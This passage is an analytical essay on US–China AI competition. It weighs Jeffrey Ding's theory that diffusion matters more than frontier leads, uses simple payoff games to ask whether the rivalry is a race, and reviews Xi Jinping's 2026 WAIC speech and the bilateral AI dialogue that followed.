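This measure is rough, and rather an odd one for Ding to use, because publishing at an elite conference is a sign of research ability, whereas his theory is about ordinary engineers. It also counts a huge university and a tiny one equally, and its data are from before ChatGPT. China has since pushed its universities to offer AI degrees, although Ding is sceptical of this because it reminds him of Japan's centralised approach. The index, meanwhile, measures access to technology in general, so it can't show how many companies are using AI.

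Kang points to another figure in Ding's book that counts against a diffusion deficit. Between 1978 and 2007, 78% of China's growth came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers, equipment and education don't explain. Much of that presumably came from adopting technology and methods from abroad. So China has been good at diffusion before, at least while it was poor and had a lot to copy. Ding acknowledges that latecomers can sometimes adopt a technology faster than the country that pioneered it.

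### The podcast episode of March 2025

Ding came on Sinica in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek had impressed the world. Kuo asked him whether China, with its powerful technology companies and new enthusiasm for open source, was at last closing its diffusion deficit.

In CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast dated the same day, Ding said the United States was still better placed to spread AI through its economy because more of its training institutions met a basic standard. He later told UBS that China has exceptional companies at the frontier, such as DeepSeek, but that he would be very surprised if it came to lead in diffusion, since it is well behind in cloud computing and many of its businesses haven't digitised their records properly.

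Open source should help China more than a few successful companies can. If a business can download a good model for free, it has one less reason to put off using AI. But it still needs usable data and the kind of ordinary engineer Ding describes to adapt the model. Companies in other countries can download the same model, so open source gives China no obvious advantage over those countries.

Kuo also planned to discuss China's successes with other technologies. Mobile payments and high-speed rail both spread very quickly. In *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal in Global Technology Flows*, Kuo (2026) put the rail network at 47,000 km, which Chan said was more than in the rest of the world combined. Ding treats both technologies as exceptions to China's general record, and the notes to the 2025 episode describe such successes as "non-GPT", meaning not general-purpose.

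AI does differ from railways and mobile payments, though saying so could sound like an excuse for ignoring inconvenient evidence. The state can plan a railway, pay for it and order its own companies to build it, and passengers only have to buy a ticket. A shopkeeper can accept mobile payments by doing little more than displaying a code. To get much out of AI, thousands of companies have to reorganise their work, each in its own way. A government can't do that for them, though it can make it cheaper and train the people they need.

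### When a lead at the frontier would be enough

A simple illustration shows how much adoption can matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose country A has the best AI, which makes the firms that use it 10% more productive, but only 20% of firms do. Country B's AI is slightly worse and raises productivity by 8%, but 50% of firms use it. If all firms are the same size and the others gain nothing, then

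overall gain = share of firms using AI × gain per firm using it.

Country A gains 0.20 × 10% = 2%, and B gains 0.50 × 8% = 4%. If adoption stays the same, A overtakes B only if its gain per firm exceeds 20%, two and a half times B's. A could also match B by getting twice as many firms to use the AI it already has, which is roughly what Ding wants the US to do.

Suppose B always gets the same gain per firm as A, but six months later, which is roughly the current lag between Chinese and American models. For A's AI to be two and a half times as useful as B's, its usefulness would have to grow by a factor of more than six a year (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). Ordinary progress is unlikely to achieve that, since a better model doesn't make a firm more productive in proportion to its test scores. But AI that does AI research might speed up progress enormously, and A's lead could also grow well beyond six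 months. The example therefore shows how large the effect of this kind of self-improvement has to be, but doesn't refute people who expect it.

Ding called this view reasonable when EIG's interviewer discussed it with him in December 2024, but he replied that putting AI to commercial use would be messier than the theory of self-improvement suggests. People would still have to deploy and monitor the systems, and companies would have to reorganise, so AI would still take a long time to spread.

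Ding's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a brilliant model would transform the economy overnight. But it assumes that better AI doesn't make adoption much easier. An AI agent that can read a company's messy records, connect to its software and explain itself to the staff could do much of the work of Ding's ordinary engineer. In the illustration, A's share of firms would then rise along with its gain per firm. Ding partly conceded this in the same interview when he said that adopting AI agents might become mostly a matter of communicating with them well. Wei and Solingen asked directly whether AI is a special case because it could drive its own diffusion, but Ding didn't address this in his response to the reviewers.

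The theory also applies less to military power. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, if the fear is that a rival's best model will break into American computer networks, the number of Chinese factories using it matters little.

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding later described the disagreement as one between a sprint to AGI, which has a finish line a few years away, and an "AI diffusion marathon", which takes decades and has no obvious end. He used the marathon phrase again at the Johns Hopkins panel in April 2026.

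### Is China adopting AI faster now?

China's government clearly takes diffusion seriously. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched an "AI+" policy to add AI to industry, science, public services and many other areas. The policy sets targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% "penetration" by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The notes to Sinica's July 2026 episode describe that year's WAIC as a sector-by-sector tour of the entire Chinese economy with AI added. The conference sold or gave out about 200,000 tickets.

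Some analysts think the policy is working. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment matters more than having the best model, but concludes that China may already be years ahead, citing AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Research summarised by Harvard D3 describes a "diffusion-forward" Chinese strategy that focuses on the physical economy, while American companies focus on office work and AGI.

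These examples are a real challenge to Ding's argument, but ports and power grids are places where the Chinese state can order a new technology and pay for it, as it did with railways. Ding's test is whether AI reaches a small business in a county town in Qinghai, a poor inland province. The signs there are less encouraging for China. Ding told UBS that Chinese companies are less willing than American ones to pay for language models, and he thinks this weak demand may be the most important reason Chinese labs invest so much less than their American rivals. Some Chinese companies may be using free models, though, which sales figures would miss.

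Business surveys in the two countries won't settle the matter. Ding says he would ignore a finding that 90% of firms in some industry are "using AI", because respondents interpret the question differently and exaggerate. Even an honest survey would measure only the share of firms using AI, not the gain per firm. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot would count the same as one that has redesigned its factory around AI. A target for "penetration" has the same problem, and gives officials a reason to count generously.

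Ding would rather look at whether ordinary companies are advertising for people with AI skills, and at how many tokens different industries use. Neither measure is perfect, since a company can waste tokens, but hiring and tokens both cost money and are harder to exaggerate.

The United States could also lose its advantage through its own mistakes. Ding welcomed the Trump administration's recognition that slow adoption is holding AI back, but in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) he compared its efforts to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out". He worries most about restrictions on foreign students and cuts to higher education, which threaten the supply of engineers. His forecast that the US will win the AI race in the long run depends on policies he thinks the country is now undermining.

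On balance, Ding's general theory has better support than his application of it to China. The historical cases are persuasive, but the best-known numbers on China's diffusion deficit are several years old and measure AI adoption only indirectly. They don't rule out that China has since caught up in state-run industries but remains behind in small private firms.

### Chinese models in American companies

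Chinese AI is also spreading abroad, which is different from spreading through China. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng urged China to win over third countries with open-source technology and low prices, and so gain commercial and political influence. But when an American startup builds its product on a Chinese open-weight model, any productivity gain is American. In Ding's terms, this is diffusion in the United States, much as American industry once benefited from German chemistry.

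The claim that some 80% of Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio companies run on Chinese open models is probably a distortion. It seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, who told The Economist in August 2025 that he estimated an 80% chance that a startup pitching to the firm with an open model was using a Chinese one. That was a rough guess about startups that use open models, and many use only closed ones. If a quarter of startups used open models, for example, 80% of those would be 20% of the total.

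Large companies use them too. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as very good, fast and cheap.

By July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly looking for ways to shut the models out of the US. The notes to Sinica's episode that month list three options: adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, a draft executive order, and existing supply-chain security powers. They describe all three as a poor fit for the problem. The Entity List, for instance, mainly restricts what Americans can export to a company. It wasn't designed to stop them from downloading models the company gives away, and a business that already has the weights can keep running them without help from China.

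A narrower ban, covering only government work and sensitive infrastructure, would be easier to enforce, and Washington could combine it with support for American open models. If Ding is right, the support would matter at least as much as the ban. Without an American replacement that is about as good and as cheap, some companies would use less AI.

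## Whether there is an AI race

Senior American officials tend to treat the race as a fact. In a clip played in the Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." The episode's two guests, David Edelman, who worked on cyber policy in the Obama White House, and Kyle Chan, both thought "race" was the wrong word.

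The claim is easier to judge in parts. For it to be fully true, four things have to hold:

1. Both countries want the same thing, usually AGI.
2. Both are trying to get it the same way, by training ever larger models on ever more compute.
3. What one country gains, the other loses.
4. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.

Selina Xu questioned all four premises at the Johns Hopkins conference in April 2026, when the moderator asked the panel for a sentence or two on whether "rivalry" was the right frame. She thought it was unclear whether China was racing towards AGI, whether its leaders believed the winner would gain a permanent advantage, and whether it was copying Silicon Valley's strategy of adding compute. She also doubted that the US would be immune if AI destabilised China. She raised doubts without refuting the premises, so each still needs checking against the evidence.

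### Goals and routes

Chan thinks China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that people there take AI very seriously but want it mainly for factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government services, much as they earlier wanted computers and the internet. American labs are racing each other to AGI, and Chan cited estimates that spending on American data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

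Chinese policy fits this description. The State Council's AI+ targets for 2027 and 2030 measure how widely people use AI, not how close Chinese models are to AGI. The labs are harder to classify. Chan said that some Chinese founders talk about AGI but that it mostly isn't their overriding goal. But some sound committed to it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence. Such statements help with recruitment and share prices, so they are weak evidence of a company's priorities, whether they come from Chinese or American executives. The Chinese government probably wants mainly diffusion, while several leading Chinese labs probably want AGI as well.

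It's also unclear where the finish line would be. Edelman said that nobody will be notified when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already exists.

American interest in AGI has an unusual history. At the conference, Henry Farrell told Alondra Nelson that he had read a lot of science fiction as a young man in Ireland, but never expected ideas like the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human understanding, to become central to the American debate about AI. Nelson, a Californian, began her answer with the culture that Silicon Valley grew out of, including former hippie communities, the early online community the WELL, and the "Californian ideology", a blend of counterculture and faith in technology and markets. She credited this culture with some remarkable software and companies.

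This history may help explain why Americans chase AGI when officials in Beijing don't. It doesn't show that AGI is a fantasy, since an idea can come from science fiction and still be right. In *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), Robert Wright told the law professor Alan Rozenshtein that he was hearing fewer and fewer people dismiss AI as hype, now that it had proved theorems no human had proved.

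Xu acknowledged that China may be taking a different route only because it lacks compute, in which case the difference results more from American export controls than from Chinese intentions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 supports this reading, because a lab that builds so large a model while depending on Nvidia chips abroad is scaling up as far as it can. Chan also described Chinese efforts to cope with the shortage by linking large numbers of weaker chips and getting more out of each one.

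Chan expects China to innovate faster in robotics because it has the strongest supply chain for robot parts and by far the largest manufacturing industry. Robots working in Chinese factories also collect data that their makers can use to train better robots. So the two countries are developing language models in much the same way, but China is taking its own approach in the physical economy.

### Gains and losses

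American and Chinese developers depend on each other more than their governments would like. Chan told Brookings that many American developers like cheap, adaptable Chinese models, while many Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude, though Anthropic is making this harder. He has also argued that the two economies are "re-coupling" despite political pressure to separate, because of their scale, market incentives and complementary technologies. One example in the notes to his Sinica episode is Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and its Chinese vehicle supplier Zeekr.

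According to the notes, Chan and Kuo also discussed the gravity model, which economists use to predict trade. In this model, countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Chan and Kuo discussed whether political distance could outweigh the pull of two huge technology industries. It may be doing so for advanced chips. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence, as it tried to build up its own industry.

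The best evidence for the zero-sum view comes from cybersecurity. If Chinese hackers find a flaw in American software and keep it secret, they gain at America's expense. Chan rejects the race as a general description, but he wants the US to keep a lead in this area. He said it would be bad for the US if China were first to have a model as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding software flaws, and could test it on American defences. Edelman was more hopeful about defence, because much of the world's software has many flaws and no expert looking after it, and AI that finds and fixes them could help defenders a great deal. But he warned that AI lets attackers work much faster.

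Edelman also worried that the two countries could start a war by mistake, which would benefit neither. For example, an anti-aircraft system that uses some AI might shoot down a plane, and nobody could explain why. Each government would have less time than before to decide what to do and to talk to the other.

Mieke Eoyang accepted the word "rivalry" at the conference, whether or not it describes the relationship accurately. In the Sinica notes, the reason given for one "yes" is that both sides believe in it. That belief matters because a government that believes it has a rival will restrict chips, close off its models and break into networks, and the other government has to deal with that whatever it thinks of the word. Edelman thought the race was more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in the US, where he saw people using it more to justify policies afterwards. According to Asia Times,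 Chinese state media and commentators have used the idea too, saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

Still, calling the US and China rivals is a weaker claim than saying they are in a race, because rivals can compete for decades without wanting the same thing or having a finish line. Eoyang can therefore be right that the two countries are rivals even if Xu is right to doubt that they are racing.

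Samm Sacks answered that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". Ryan Hass, the Brookings host, pointed out, for example, that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its push for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. But people who deny there is a race can also have interests, as some of Sinica's guests do, so Sacks's point doesn't settle whether there is one.

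### A lasting advantage

Even if the first three premises were weak, the fourth could justify hurrying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

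Wright disagrees with Amodei but considers him sincere, unlike some people in Silicon Valley. As Wright explained Amodei's reasoning, progress gets faster as AI approaches superintelligence, so a lead of two or three months could become enormous. On this view, it would be reckless for America to give up its current lead of about six months. America's advantage in compute strengthens the argument, since AI research itself takes a lot of compute. And if an authoritarian government won, other countries might not get a second chance.

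American companies have led since 2023 and Chinese labs have stayed a few months behind, so being first hasn't brought a lasting advantage yet. This is only weak evidence against Amodei, whose argument is about a threshold not yet reached.

Wright's objection holds even if Amodei is right about the threshold. Wright took it from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (Xu's employer) and a third author. If two nuclear-armed superpowers both believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the other completely, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to act before it loses, possibly with a military strike. This belief makes the last part of the race dangerous, whether or not it is true. Someone on Amodei's side could reply that the danger is worth accepting, because nuclear deterrence has survived decades of mutual fear and a Chinese lead would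 be worse than an unstable American one, but this would not reduce the danger.

### "But China!"

Wright uses "But China!" as shorthand for the argument that the US can't regulate AI, or slow it down, because it has to beat China. He thinks some people in Silicon Valley use this argument because it is a convenient way to avoid regulation. He argues that AI will disrupt jobs, family life and security all at once, and that people need time to adapt. So when a company complains that a rule would slow it down, he would like to answer that this is "a feature, not a bug".

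Wright rejects the slogan mainly because some risks cross borders. A terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon could start a pandemic anywhere, and a self-replicating hacking program could spread from one country's data centres to another's. No country can protect itself from these risks by regulating only its own companies. It also has to know that nobody elsewhere is building certain kinds of AI, which he thinks is harder to check than nuclear arms. He therefore wants both inspections and "organic transparency", the knowledge that people pick up about a country when they are on good terms with it and deal with it constantly.

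Rozenshtein was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that even the most extreme China hawks would like to cooperate if they could, just as early Cold War strategists would have been glad to abolish nuclear weapons. The difficulty is building institutions that let each side trust the other to keep its word. This objection is serious because a shared danger gives both countries a reason to make an agreement, but each may still be tempted to break it. Wright agreed that the challenge was huge. He favours as little global governance as the technology allows, since a bad world government would have no competitors.

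### Two games

Two simple games show how much depends on that temptation. In both, each of two countries chooses whether to race or hold back. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| Your country | The other country | Your payoff in game A | Your payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

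Let *p* be the probability that the other country holds back. In game A, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoffs are

racing: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

holding back: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*.

Racing is better by exactly 1, whatever the other country does. Both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each.

In game B, which game theorists call a stag hunt, the average payoffs are

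racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

holding back: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.

Holding back is now better if *p* is more than one half.

The games differ only in whether it is better to win alone or for both countries to hold back. Someone who expects the winner to gain a huge and lasting advantage will think the world looks like game A, while someone who expects a lone winner to face runaway AI or a desperate nuclear rival will think it looks more like game B. So Amodei and Wright could agree on all the logic and still disagree about policy.

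The two games also need different remedies. In game A, reassurance is useless because each country does better by racing even if the other is certain to hold back. An agreement would need inspections and an expected penalty of more than 1 for racing. In game B, talks could be enough if they convinced each side that the other would probably hold back.

A hawk can accept game B and still want to race, either because the hawk thinks China is unlikely to hold back or because holding back alone may be worse than the payoff in the table. If that payoff is 0 instead of 1, holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Real countries also choose repeatedly, can hold back to different degrees, and don't fully control their companies. American labs would still be racing each other if China had no AI industry.

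### Xi Jinping's speech

In July 2026 Xi Jinping appeared in person at WAIC for the first time and gave what Kuo considered by far his most extensive public statement on AI. In Sinica's episode on the conference, Kuo thought it remarkable that Xi began by crediting the US as the birthplace of the field, at Dartmouth in summer 1956. Xi announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members and offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places and regional cooperation centres. He ended by calling on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

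Xi wouldn't talk this way if he cared only about reaching AGI first. But speeches are easy to make, and an organisation with 29 founding members could also help China gain influence over its rival. The episode notes recommend "healthy skepticism" about whether Beijing will deliver what Xi offered.

Translation makes the speech harder to interpret. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and harmful behaviour by the AI itself, while security means protection against enemies. A Chinese official who calls for AI *ānquán* could mean either or both. *Kěkòng*, "controllable", is also ambiguous. Chinese technology policy has long paired the two words, often to favour domestic suppliers that a foreign government can't cut off. An American could easily take the phrase as a promise to keep AI under human control when the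 official is talking about a secure supply of chips.

However, concern about accidents does seem to be growing. According to the notes, China's AI safety community has shifted its attention from bias and deepfakes towards chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and loss of control. The notes also describe a feedback loop in which each government increasingly treats AI as a matter of national security, leaving the people who work on safety with fewer resources.

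### The US–China dialogue

When Sacks and Triolo recorded the July episode, the US and Chinese governments were preparing for AI talks in September. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold such talks, which would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The podcast's participants felt that this was "a last, best chance" because AI that improves itself was progressing rapidly.

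The talks did take place, as part of trade negotiations in the US shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described them as the two sides' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to make the dialogue ongoing, hold another round by November and set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The announcement from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used "artificial intelligence".

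In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

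Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He referred to "any military decisions" at one point but only to "major" operations at another, and the narrower wording would leave room for a lot of automated fighting. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but includes no specific agreement about the military. Neither account describes a separate November round of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether that round took place.

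The two governments have meanwhile kept competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. After the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead. The US can pursue that aim while talking to China. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials argued that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

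The incident channel could help even countries determined to race, since a quick explanation might stop an accident from looking like an attack. For it to work that way, both sides need to agree on what counts as a serious incident and who answers the call. Trump and Xi have another chance to settle this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
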